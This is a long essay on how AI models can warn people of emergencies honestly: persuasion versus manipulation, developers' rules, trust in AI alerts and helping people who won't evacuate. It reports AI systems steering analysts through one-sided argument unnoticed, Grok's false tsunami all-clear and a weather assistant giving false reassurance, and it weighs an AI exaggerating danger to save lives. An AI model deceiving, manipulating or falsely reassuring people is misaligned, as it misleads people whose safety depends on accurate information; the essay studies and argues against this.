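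Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. A siren at three in the morning gets people moving before they can reflect at all, but the word "sufficiently" leaves room for it. A household with carbon monoxide in the bedrooms has very little time to deliberate, and people can ask questions once they are outside.

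Susser and colleagues' account suggests the most practical check, which is whether the message would still work if the assistant disclosed its method. The assistant can say "I'm telling you it could kill you because it could" without weakening the warning, but saying "I'm leaving out that this is probably a muscle, so that you'll go" would reveal the fact it meant to withhold.

Frightening language can pass all these tests. On 28 August 2005, as Hurricane Katrina approached, the forecaster Robert Ricks issued a bulletin from the National Weather Service office near New Orleans warning that most of the area would be "uninhabitable for weeks". Ricks later recalled looking through the prepared statements for ones to remove and finding none he could justify cutting. Much of what the bulletin predicted came true.

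### Influence without understanding

A truthful warning can work for reasons that have little to do with what it tells people. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie et al., 2015) describes an example from Google's Chrome browser, which shows a warning when it can't confirm that a connection to a website is private. Many users clicked through the warning, and the Chrome team rewrote it in simpler language so that people would understand and heed it. The team also used what it calls opinionated design, making the safe choice a bright button and putting the way to continue to the site behind a plain link.

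In a field experiment, the share of users who stayed off the site rose by nearly 30 percentage points. Their understanding did not improve as much. The team wrote that they had failed to make the warning well understood, and credited the rise in compliance to its design.

This result is unusually good evidence because it records what people did when they received a real warning. It also suggests that a developer could get more people to leave a house by making the gas emergency line a large button and moving the letter to the landlord out of sight. That seems acceptable if the text is true and the man can still reach his letter. He can see which choice the assistant favours and why.

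But Chrome's approach is better suited to the first few seconds of an emergency than to the hours after it, because people who comply without understanding the danger may not keep complying. Someone who leaves a website needs to know nothing more about the danger, but someone who leaves a house still has to decide, for example, whether to go back for a coat or return when the headache fades. If he left only because a button was large, he may well go back in.

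An AI can also influence people through argument without their appearing to notice. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to study data from a fictional farming cooperative using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The analysts had to recommend whether to expand or end an advisory programme for farmers. Along the way, they made four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The researchers told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

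The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that even those who had already taken the opposite side switched in 60% of cases. When they justified their decisions afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Some of the other 85% may have been aware of its influence, because people who are asked why they chose a method usually give the reason for it, not where they heard it.

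The 86% covers only the four decisions about method, though Wright applies it to the final recommendation too. In that recommendation, the agent's assigned preference shifted choices by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

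KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of decisions, an AI agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position. The agent seldom explained why a competent person might choose differently, but it did not need to lie to persuade analysts. An assistant that notices a danger nobody else suspects will also usually speak first. If an honest, one-sided case is this persuasive, exaggeration may add little, and people may not catch the assistant's mistakes.

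There are good reasons to doubt that an urgent warning would have a similar effect. The analysts had asked for help and could follow the advice as easily as ignore it, whereas the man with the boiler asked for a letter and would have to wake his children and take them out into the rain. The analysts also knew the statistics but not the farming, while he has his own explanation for his headache. The Anthropic study used a single task with invented data, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

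The agent in the study had also been told to take a side, but its preference wasn't unusual. KIberblick reports that an agent without such instructions chose the same five options in 91% of runs. However, the study's options were designed to be equally defensible, and "leave the house" and "go to bed" are not. An assistant doesn't need to give both sides equal space when one could be fatal. It should still include any fact that would change the person's decision, such as a carbon monoxide alarm that has just tested clear.

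### What the rules allow

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith list protections for users that a company building a product on Claude can't remove. Claude must not psychologically manipulate users "against their own interests", for example by "creating false urgency". It must also refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when a human life is at risk.

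These two rules are compatible, because a real danger makes the urgency true. The phrase "against their own interests" is harder to apply, because someone could argue that exaggerating a gas leak serves the man's interests and so escapes the ban. The constitution's separate rules on honesty mostly rule out that argument. They require Claude to convey no more confidence than it has and to avoid creating false impressions, even through "technically true statements" or "selective emphasis", with no exception for a person's own good. The constitution does not make honesty an absolute constraint, but it says honesty should function as something close to one.

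The same rules permit appeals to emotion that are "accurate and relevant", such as telling a father that the gas could kill his children. They also condemn vague answers meant to placate someone, like calling the leak an "air quality concern" to keep him calm.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces five underlying values, including harm minimization, honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and that agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An exaggerated warning violates both of these values, but silence would violate harm minimization, which includes taking account of foreseeable consequences.

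Earlier versions were more specific about emergencies. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI (2025) promised people "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information" in its own consumer products, and ruled out using its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* quotes a heading from an earlier version, "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm". The guidance under it told models to offer warnings and safety information, but not to persuade people through emotional manipulation or threats. This is OpenAI's closest counterpart to Anthropic's pair of rules.

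In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the guidance has probably survived in some form. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Whether to exaggerate a warning to save someone's life is one of those difficult cases.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is narrower. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely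 to. A separate clause covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

| Rule | Exaggerated warning that sends someone outside for an hour | Silence about a likely gas leak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's constitution | Breaks the honesty rules | Breaks the rule on risks to life |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Conflicts with honesty and human agency | Conflicts with harm minimization |
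| AI Act, Article 5 | Probably lawful, because the harm is slight | Not covered |

The law could still apply to an exaggeration that causes serious harm, for example if a system deliberately overstated a flood and people drove into deep water to escape it. But for most warnings the developers' own rules are stricter than the law, and those rules only state how the models are meant to behave. Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

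### Exaggerating to save a life

Suppose an assistant puts the chance of carbon monoxide in a man's house at 30%. It tells him so, and he replies that he'll take his chances and go to bed. The assistant could now write, "Your house is full of carbon monoxide." Why shouldn't it, if this would get him and his two children outside?

There is a serious case for lying to make a family act on a warning about gas. If the gas is there, the lie saves three lives, and if it isn't, the family loses an hour's sleep. Many people would tell this lie to a neighbour without guilt, and the neighbour would probably thank them. A rule against it seems to put an assistant's record of honesty above three people's lives.

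An assistant, however, makes this choice many times. Askell and Carlsmith describe Claude as being in "an unusually repeated game", because one dishonest act can damage trust across all its conversations. They suggest imagining 1,000 people sending the same message and choosing the best reply for all of them. If the risk is 30% and the assistant tells everyone that their house is full of gas, it will be wrong for 700 of them, and many will learn this from a fire crew. If it tells them the risk is 30%, none of those 700 will find that it said something false.

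As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 people a year are in real danger, and 40% act on an honest warning while 50% act on an exaggerated one. Exaggerating protects 100 more people in the first year. If people then learn that the warnings are exaggerated and compliance falls to 35%, exaggerated warnings protect 50 fewer people each year than honest ones would have, which cancels the first-year gain after two more years. If compliance falls only to 45%, exaggerating continues to protect more people every year.

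Research on false alarms suggests that people who receive few warnings may forgive a wrong one, so the argument that exaggerated warnings erode trust is weaker than it first appears, at least if the exaggeration stays secret. But the major developers publish their rules. If one of them announced that its assistant overstates danger for people's own good, users would discount every warning, including the accurate ones.

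In September 2008, as Hurricane Ike approached Texas, the National Weather Service warned that people in one- and two-storey homes who ignored evacuation orders would "face certain death". The storm surge was deadly, but most of the thousands of people who stayed on Galveston Island survived. *Storm Surge and "Certain Death"* (Morss and Hayden, 2010) reports that residents interviewed afterwards had mixed opinions of the statement.

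*Understanding Public Hurricane Evacuation Decisions and Responses to Forecast and Warning Messages* (Morss, Demuth and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which residents of the Miami area read different messages about an imaginary hurricane. People who read about extreme impacts from the storm surge were more inclined to evacuate, but they also rated the information as more overblown and its source as less reliable. A message about the height of the surge also raised people's intention to leave. The experiment measured intentions rather than actual evacuations, but it suggests that a specific fact can achieve some of the effect of a dramatic description with less loss of trust.

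The assistant might also be wrong, since it can't see the boiler and its 30% estimate may be badly calibrated. If it tells a man 30%, he can add what he knows, perhaps that his headaches began a week before the boiler trouble or that his daughter has a headache too. He has no reason to mention either if it tells him the gas is certainly there. Exaggeration therefore removes one of the few checks on the assistant's errors, most often when the evidence is thin, because strong evidence needs no exaggeration.

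An adult like the man with chest tightness may reasonably accept a 3% risk to himself to avoid a hospital bill, and an assistant that tells him the danger is certain has made that decision for him. The father has a weaker claim to accept a 30% risk for his sleeping children, which is a reason to press him harder but not to lie. If it's true, the assistant should tell him, "There's a real chance that your children are breathing a gas that could kill them tonight."

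An exaggerated warning should be compared with the best honest one, which names the children, gives him one easy thing to do and answers his objection. No study has measured how many more lives the exaggeration would save. If it saved many more, the case for exaggerating would be much harder to dismiss. Until someone shows that it does, a developer who allowed exaggeration would be giving up the assistant's honesty for a benefit that may not exist.

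### A test for a draft warning

A developer can put these questions to a draft, or have the model do so before it replies:

1. What evidence supports each claim, including any claim about how soon the person must act?
2. What will the reader believe about the likelihood and severity of the harm, and does the assistant's own estimate support that belief?
3. Would the warning still work if the assistant explained why it chose these words and what it left out?
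4. Do the capitals, sounds and repetition match the time available?
5. Does the warning give the person something they can do, and a reason to think it will help?

Take this draft to the man with the boiler:

> YOUR CHILDREN ARE BEING POISONED. Every second you waste reading this brings them closer to death. What kind of father goes to bed now?

The assistant has evidence only that carbon monoxide might be poisoning someone. The draft will leave the man believing that there is definitely a leak and that he has only seconds to act, and neither belief matches the estimate. The last sentence wouldn't hold up if the assistant disclosed its only purpose, which is to shame him. Capitals are defensible when a family may have carbon monoxide in the house, but here they emphasise the false part. The draft also fails the last question because it never tells him to go outside.

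The revision keeps the children, because the danger to them is real and he may not have thought of it:

> Wake your children and take them outside NOW. Your boiler may be leaking carbon monoxide, which can kill people in their sleep. Getting into fresh air stops you all breathing it in. Call the gas emergency line from outside, and they'll check the house.

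## Why people believe or doubt a warning from an AI

The man with the boiler opened the assistant for help with a letter, and now it is telling him to take his children out into the rain. Even if the message is clear and honest, he could still wonder why he should believe a chatbot about gas.

Researchers have begun to compare warnings from AI with warnings from people. Most of their experiments took place online and used imaginary hazards or messages that weren't urgent, so we can only infer from them how people would respond in a real emergency.

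### Government warnings and AI warnings

*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* describes two online experiments with 599 residents of China. People trusted the government's warnings more than an AI's. When both sources gave the same warning, people trusted it more and were more inclined to protect themselves. When the sources conflicted, people tended to follow the higher-level warning, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it.

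People may act on an AI's warning even though they trust it less than an official one. This helps when the AI notices a flood that officials have missed, but does harm when the AI is wrong and officials have judged the danger correctly.

*Mismatch between warning information and protective behavior* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 619 people in China on how warnings affect disaster preparations. Warnings from an AI, from experts and from both all had a significant effect, but the combined warning had less effect than the other two added together. The effect of the AI's warnings varied substantially with people's education. Bian and colleagues attribute the weak combined effect to information fatigue. A simpler explanation is that the experts had already persuaded most of the people whom the AI could have persuaded. Either way, the result is compatible with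 the other experiments, because a second warning can help even if it adds less than it would have achieved alone.

Agreement between two sources deserves extra trust only if they reached their conclusions separately. An assistant that passes on a flood warning hasn't confirmed it, and shouldn't imply that it has. If the assistant adds that a gauge upstream has risen two metres since noon, that is closer to a second source, although the weather service probably used the same gauge.

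### Why AI-written messages can seem more credible

Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?* reports a seemingly opposite result. In February 2025, when Austin was at risk of unexpected freezes, University of Texas researchers ran Facebook ads about emergency preparation. The AI-written ads caused more concern, and people often found them more credible. The human-written ads made people feel safer, but Lucy Atkinson, one of the researchers, points out that people who feel safe may see no need to prepare.

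The difference may come partly from the task. A government has an advantage in warning that a disaster is coming because it has the instruments and authority to do so. Advice on preparing for cold weather depends less on either, so clear writing may be enough to make it credible.

Telling people who wrote a warning may also affect how they respond. The Chinese experiments asked people to respond to a named source, whereas the Texas researchers compared texts, and Texas Connect doesn't mention that the advertisements told readers who wrote them. Readers who don't know the author can judge only the writing. The populations also differed. City officials told the Texas team that some communities in Austin were less trusting of institutions, and Junfeng Jiao, another of the researchers, thinks age is one of the biggest influences on trust in AI.

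The article gives no sample sizes, so the Texas result is weak evidence. But both findings could be true, because people can like how an AI writes and still prefer to hear about a flood from the government. An assistant relaying an official alert can meet both preferences by naming the agency that issued it and explaining the alert in plain words.

### What happens when people know an AI wrote it

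Developers may worry that people will ignore a warning once they know an AI wrote it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar question on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read an AI-written argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it.

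The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The rise was about one point smaller with the AI label than with the human label, with a confidence interval from 2.9 points smaller to 0.8 points larger. It was almost the same with the AI label as with no label. About 95% of participants who saw the AI label believed it, so the small differences can't be explained by people overlooking the label.

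Older people were an exception, responding about three points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one. This matters for home monitors because many of their users are old. The experiment's conditions also favoured AI. The label described the model as an expert, few people had strong views on the policies, and agreeing with a policy takes much less effort than leaving a house at night.

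Cheng, in *Building trust in AI during crises*, reports that people surveyed in the United States and Britain trusted crisis messages more when the sender disclosed the use of AI, especially if a human had overseen it. Florida State University's *SCOM Assistant Professor Publishes Article on AI-Scripted Responses to Crises* describes an experiment in which participants didn't necessarily mind crisis responses with an AI label. But in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), one participant said an AI label "makes me trust it less", while others saw no difference in reliability and still others trusted AI more.

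A developer therefore has little to gain by hiding that a warning comes from an AI, and could lose a lot of trust if users found out. The benefit of human oversight is harder to get. Nobody reviews the assistant's message to the man with the boiler before he reads it, so the assistant can't claim that anyone has. But it can give him the number of the gas emergency line, where a person will answer.

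Messages that teach people about AI's faults seem to have more effect than a bare label. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people, in which such messages cut the persuasive effect of AI conversations about politics by 48% without significantly lowering overall trust in generative AI. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a structured explanation of AI's risks with a standard disclaimer in a study of 500 people. The explanation lowered trust in AI for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, but it didn't make people more confident about when to rely on AI.

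Neither study tested a correct warning about immediate danger. If the same scepticism applied to such a warning, explaining the faults of chatbots alongside it could lead someone to stay in a house full of gas. That explanation belongs in the product's introduction or help pages, where people can read it at leisure.

### Evidence people find convincing

The kind of evidence an AI cites also affects how much people trust it. In *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) showed 140 Americans with an average age of 66 storyboards about Robin, a voice assistant in an older man's home. Robin gave him routine reminders and emergency alerts, and justified each one with either live data from the home or something he had said earlier. Participants rated Robin higher for trust and reliance when it cited live data, which was especially helpful in emergencies.

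The differences were small, averaging 0.10 points on a five-point scale for trust, and nobody in the study was in danger. Still, the result suggests that "The detector in the hall is reading high for carbon monoxide" is a better warning than "You mentioned a headache yesterday". The man with the boiler has no detector, but the AI can point to the yellow flame, which he has seen for himself.

A warmer manner also made people trust and rely on Robin more, even though Robin cited the same facts. Warmth might therefore make a warning more convincing whether it is correct or mistaken.

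### How people react to an AI's mistakes

It's still uncertain whether people forgive a mistaken warning less readily from an AI than from a person. Researchers have designed an experiment to find out, in which 420 people in a disaster-prone community browse an imitation social media feed containing a hurricane alert. The alert comes from either an AI or a human, and gives either the correct shelter or a wrong address and route that local people would easily recognise. The researchers predict, but have not yet shown, that people will find the AI less credible and that its mistakes will damage trust more than a human's. Even a clear result would not show how people respond to mistakes they notice only when they reach the wrong building, which are more dangerous.

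Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard publication, reports that emergency practitioners in Florida exercises were open to using information that was only 50% accurate if they could have it within a day. Practitioners can compare a rough damage map with other reports before they send anyone out, but a family looking for a shelter at night can't, so the finding doesn't justify giving the public advice that is wrong half the time. Emergency managers also have doubts about AI. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) reports that officials in workshops and interviews said they lacked confidence in the accuracy and reliability of current models.

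### When an AI deserves doubt

*Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports that after Hurricane Isaias struck the Gulf Coast in October 2026, a county emergency manager published a graphic showing where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the Alabama coast. He had made it with a chatbot to draw attention to the risk in his county, and the meteorology was wrong. Anyone who trusts officials more than AI would have trusted this graphic because it came from an official. An assistant that finds such a graphic should check the weather service's own forecast before passing the graphic on.

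Grok's false all-clear during the July 2025 tsunami warning also looked official because it cited an agency and an exact time. It included the claim that "no impacts occurred", which nobody could have known at 3.23pm because waves didn't reach Hawaii until later that evening. The Star also reports that social media users complained of similar errors in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results. Google replied that Search updates quickly as new information appears and that it now showed a dedicated alert about the tsunami. The evidence against Google is weaker because it consists of users' complaints, whereas the newspaper quotes Grok's posts directly.

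In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) replayed real US weather data through a preparedness assistant that used Claude Sonnet 4.6. An official alert was active in 69 of the cases. The assistant falsely suggested that conditions were calm or that there was no immediate threat in 26 of those 69 (38%) when it had no access to the alerts, and in none of them when it had access.

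Telling the assistant to disclose that it couldn't see live alerts didn't reduce false reassurance. It gave false reassurance in 31 cases (45%), compared with 26 originally, a difference that could easily be chance. It clearly disclosed that it lacked live alerts in only 12 cases. Developers who can't supply live alerts therefore can't count on such an instruction to protect users.

Even with access to the official alert data, an assistant given only basic instructions reported some danger on 28 of 32 days with no alert, though nearly always a minor one. Adding one sentence, which told it to say plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency, cut this to 10 days. The complete product, which had fuller instructions, reported no danger on any of the 32 days.

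Fadurudeen built the assistant, judged all the responses without a second rater, and revised the scoring categories after seeing early results. The data came from a few days in October and included almost no tornadoes or hurricanes. The exact percentages may differ elsewhere, but the scoring is unlikely to explain a difference of 26 to 0.

The study also found a simpler fault in the assistant's software, which didn't check whether an alert was marked "Test" or "Actual" and so could have told someone to flee because of a test. All ten tsunami warnings in an early version of the data were tests.

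An accurate alert can change as AI systems pass it along. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read texts about artificial sweeteners, either in the original or after a long chain of AI systems had relayed them. They rated the relayed versions half a point to a full point more credible on a seven-point scale, even when the original was cautious. If the same happens to a forecast, "flooding is possible" could become "flooding is expected." Showing the official wording lets the user catch the change.

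### Making a warning easy to check

An assistant relaying an alert should name the agency, give the time of issue and link to the alert. Grok's post shows that users can't rely on a name and time if the model can invent them. The software should copy the agency's name, the time and the alert's status directly from the official feed, and leave the model to explain what the alert means for the user.

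The assistant should also separate the official information from its own inferences. Suppose a camper asks for a dinner recipe while a flash flood warning is in force:

> Leave your tent and climb away from Mill Creek now. The National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning for the creek at 4.10pm. You said you're camping beside it, so I think you're in danger. Once you're well above the water, you can read the official warning here.

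The camper can tell that the warning comes from the weather service and that the assistant worked out the location. If the tent is beside a different creek, the camper can correct the location.

People have learned to distrust links in unexpected messages, so a warning should use them carefully. In May 2026, thousands of people in Austin received genuine emergency messages telling them to shelter or evacuate, and to click on links they didn't recognise. Many found the messages unclear or even "spammy", according to KEDT's *Austin Police commit to making emergency alerts clearer after confusing, 'spammy' texts* (2026). The link should show the agency's name, and the warning should make sense to someone who never opens it. A phone number or the name of a local radio station gives people another way to check the warning, which they usually want to do before acting (researchers call this "milling").

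Some warnings leave no time to check. When earthquakes struck Venezuela, phone alerts from Google reached people outside the epicentre only seconds before the shaking, so anyone who stopped to look for confirmation would still have been looking when it began. When people have only seconds to act, the assistant should tell them to protect themselves first and check afterwards, and never to wait for confirmation.

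### When the official alert is missing or late

An AI sometimes has no official alert to cite. No agency issues alerts for one family's boiler, so the lack of one is no evidence that the boiler is safe. For a flood, the lack of an alert is some evidence of safety, but officials can be late. Greenberg and Anderson note that more than half of local emergency agencies in the United States have at most one full-time employee. An official quoted in Rolling Stone's *Inside the Unregulated Patchwork* describes the pressure of sending an alert and has seen people freeze. People who don't read English may wait even longer. The City of Austin (2025) acknowledges that translated messages can lag behind the English ones, so an assistant that finds no alert in Vietnamese should look for one in English.

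The assistant can estimate how reassuring the silence is. Suppose it puts the chance of a flood at 20% before checking for alerts, and that officials almost never warn of floods that don't come. If they would have issued a warning by now for 90% of real floods, finding none lowers the chance to about 2.4%:

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.024

If the office would have warned of only 30% of floods by now, because the creek rises quickly and the office has one employee, the chance of a flood is still about 15% after the assistant checks and finds no alert. If the assistant hasn't checked, it has learned nothing and the chance remains 20%. Fadurudeen therefore recommends distinguishing "no alert found" from "alerts not checked", so that an assistant doesn't mistake its own lack of information for evidence that a flood is less likely.

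### When the AI and the officials disagree

| Situation | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| It can't check for official alerts | Tell the user so, explain where to check, and don't describe conditions as calm |
| It checked and found no alert | Give the time of the check, and still warn if its own evidence is strong enough |
| The official warning is more serious than its own estimate | Relay the official warning without softening it |
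| Its own estimate is more serious | Tell the user that officials haven't gone that far, give its evidence, and recommend a precaution that is safe either way |
| Officials recommend a different action | Give the official instruction, unless the person faces a more immediate danger where they are |

These rules let an assistant add caution to official advice but not take it away. A camper whom the assistant mistakenly sends uphill loses an evening, but could die if it mistakenly overrules an evacuation order. Some people might well believe the assistant over the order, since UC Merced's *Study* reports that even random advice from robots swayed people's decisions in life-or-death simulations.

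The last row is harder because neither action is always the more cautious one. After a chemical leak, officials may tell people to stay indoors and shut the windows. If an assistant tells a family to leave because that seems safer, it could send them into the cloud. Officials usually know more about where the chemical is, so the assistant should pass on their instruction. But it shouldn't tell people to stay in a house that has caught fire, because the officials didn't know about the fire.

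An AI can also defer too much to officials. If water is coming under someone's door and there is no flood warning, the AI should write, "Go upstairs now. I haven't found an official warning, but the water is already in your house." The person can see the water, so they don't have to trust the AI to believe the warning.

### Faked alerts

Official-looking alerts can be fake. Beaty describes how hackers broke into broadcasts in Russian border regions in 2023 and aired a fake announcement of martial law by Vladimir Putin. During a standoff between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a fake audio clip of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread online. Rumours can also spread without hacking or faked audio. In November 2026, social media posts predicted a national catastrophe and told Americans to prepare for at least 90 days off the grid, according to Raw Story's *'Secret emergency'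 doomsday rumors send Trump officials scrambling* (2026).

Fakes also weaken real warnings. People who know about fakes can dismiss inconvenient real evidence as fake, which legal scholars call the "liar's dividend". Beaty worries that these people will hesitate when a genuine warning arrives, and recommends that authorities use digital signatures and consistent branding. A signature would have exposed the Putin broadcast, but it proves only who sent a message, not that the message is true. Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018 came from the real agency, so a signature would have made it more convincing.

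When someone shows an assistant an alert and asks whether it's real, the assistant should look for it in the official feed and check whether it's a test. An alert that isn't there may still be real, because new ones can take time to appear. The assistant should then consider whether following the alert would do harm if it's fake. Getting under a table because of a fake earthquake alert is harmless, but entering a card number to reserve a place in a shelter is not.

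Suppose a woman receives a text ordering her to evacuate because of a wildfire and pay for a shelter through a link. If the assistant can't find the order, it could reply:

> I checked the county's website at 9.42pm and couldn't find this order, but a new one might not be posted yet. Don't open the link or pay anything. Get your family and medicines into the car now, then call the county's emergency line to ask about the order. If you see flames or thick smoke nearby, leave without waiting for an answer.

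## Helping someone who does not act, and when to contact others

People who believe a warning may still stay where they are because they have no car or won't leave without a relative. Repeating the warning solves neither problem. An assistant can ask what is stopping them and help with that, and sometimes it has to consider contacting someone else.

Most studies of why people leave or stay concern hurricanes, which usually give days of notice, so applying their findings to a gas leak or a wildfire an hour away is an inference. *Evacuation from Natural Disasters* (Thompson, Garfin and Silver, 2017) reviewed 83 articles. According to Evidence Aid's *Predictors for evacuation prior to disasters caused by natural hazards* (2024), 71 of them came from the United States and most concerned hurricanes or cyclones.

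### What predicts who leaves

*Who Leaves and Who Stays?* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2016) combined 38 studies of how people responded to real hurricane warnings with 11 that asked how they would respond to hypothetical storms. Six factors consistently predicted evacuation: receiving an official warning, living in a risk area, living in a mobile home, seeing storm conditions, seeing what other people were doing, and expecting severe personal harm.

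An assistant can use most of these honestly. It can look up whether an order covers the person's address and ask what kind of home they live in. It usually can't see the street, so it must not make up claims about what the neighbours are doing, but it can ask the person to look outside for smoke or for neighbours packing their cars.

The factors overlap, so the review doesn't show how much effect each would have alone. Officials order people out of risk areas first, and someone who sees neighbours leaving is probably closer to the storm than someone who doesn't.

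Age, sex and other demographic factors had weaker effects, which *Who Leaves and Who Stays?* suggests may be indirect. For example, income might matter mainly because poorer people are more likely to live in mobile homes. Some of these effects also change direction. For *Factors Affecting Hurricane Evacuation Intentions* (2015), Lazo, Bostrom and colleagues surveyed people around Miami and Houston. They report that willingness to leave fell with age when people imagined receiving an evacuation order, but rose with age when they imagined seeing a forecast. *Factors Associated with Hurricane Evacuation* (2021), an analysis of 36 studies, also describes earlier findings on evacuation decisions as inconsistent. An assistant shouldn't guess from someone's age whether they will leave.

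In a survey about an imaginary hurricane, *What predicts hurricane evacuation decisions?* found that the strongest predictors of an intention to leave were the beliefs that leaving would reduce harm and that staying could get the person hurt. This fits the research on efficacy, though again nobody in the survey had to leave.

An obstacle that only weakly predicts evacuation across a population can still stop a particular household from leaving. Suppose 5% of households have no car, and half of those stay for that reason. This lowers the evacuation rate by only 2.5 percentage points, a difference that could easily go undetected in a survey. But a better-worded warning won't help the households that stay for lack of a car unless someone offers them a ride.

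### Asking what is in the way

Chatbots seldom ask people who decline help what is stopping them. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, in which a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. The chatbots urged the user to get help in 8,818 replies, but asked what was stopping the user in only 173 of those (2%).

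That figure mostly reflects chatbots that kept urging the user to get help, because the script moved on as soon as a chatbot stopped recommending it. The scripted user also had no real circumstances to ask about, and some of the refusals already gave a reason, such as "you're the only one I can actually talk to". Even so, a chatbot that urges someone ten times to call a crisis line, and never asks why they won't, has left out the most useful question.

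If someone has been told to evacuate and hasn't moved, the assistant should ask "What's stopping you from leaving?" rather than "Why haven't you left?", which sounds like an accusation. If the person has already given a reason, the assistant should respond to that reason instead of asking. The table suggests replies for five common obstacles, but no study has tested these replies.

| Obstacle | What to try first | If that fails |
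|---|---|---|
| No transport | Ask a neighbour with a car, or call the local number for evacuation transport | Call emergency services early and tell them that nobody in the house can drive |
| No money | Find a free public shelter | Leave anyway, and work out where to sleep once out of danger |
| A pet | Put it in a carrier or on a lead now, and look for a shelter that takes animals | Agree on a time to stop searching for a pet that is hiding |
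| Disability or illness | Ask what help and equipment the person needs, then get them to tell the emergency operator | Move to the safest place they can reach while they wait |
| A missing relative | Find out where the relative is and who is nearest | Leave separately and agree on a place to meet |

When the best action is impossible, the assistant should offer the next best one. People who can't get out of a flooded street can go upstairs. But the second choice has to protect them, and an assistant that mentions it too early gives people an easier option than leaving.

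The assistant should then restate the deadline as a clock time, because "soon" lets people choose their own deadline. It should give the last time the person can safely leave, which is earlier than when the danger arrives. If the person keeps objecting, the assistant has to watch how much of the remaining time the conversation is using, and at some point give a short instruction instead of a full answer to each objection.

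### A woman who won't leave without her father

Suppose a wildfire is approaching a town, and at 4.10pm a woman tells an assistant she is under an evacuation order but is waiting for her father. The county may close Ridge Road, her only way out, at 5pm. She needs 15 minutes to drive clear of it, and the assistant allows another 10 for traffic, so she should set off by 4.35.

The assistant asks where her father is and whether he can get out on his own. She answers that he is 79, uses a walking frame and doesn't drive. He lives across town and isn't picking up the phone. The assistant checks the county's map and finds that the road to his house is already closed. It writes:

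> Call 911 now and give them your father's address. Tell them he's alone, can't drive and uses a walking frame. You can't reach him because the road to his house is closed, but a fire crew may be able to. Then ring his neighbours. You need to be driving by 4.35, because the county may close Ridge Road at 5.

This gives her a way to help him that works better than waiting. If the road had been open and his house five minutes away, fetching him might have been the right plan, and the assistant should have helped her do it quickly.

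At 4.22 she writes that the operator has taken the address, but the neighbours didn't answer, and she can't go without knowing. The assistant replies:

> You can keep calling him from the shelter. Text him the shelter's name now so he knows where to find you. Then put your bag and medicines in the car. You have 13 minutes.

The assistant doesn't tell her that her father is probably fine or that he would want her to go, because it doesn't know either of those things. Such reassurances are tempting to offer, but she might well realize the assistant is guessing.

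At 4.31 she decides to wait until five. Another round of argument could use up the four minutes she has left, so the assistant sends one last message and stops:

> Please go now. Five is too late to leave. If you get cut off, don't drive into the fire. Call 911, tell them where you are, and stay inside with the doors shut but unlocked.

The advice about being cut off comes last because at 4.10 it might have made staying seem manageable, but by 4.31 she may need it.

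### BEACON, an assistant for wildfire evacuation

BEACON, an app that gives wildfire evacuation guidance in multiple languages, provides some of this help. Kulkarni, Tong and colleagues built it partly because more than 80% of US phone alerts and local evacuation orders are only in English, while about 26 million residents have limited English (*Multilingual Agent System for Inclusive Wildfire Evacuation Guidance*, 2026).

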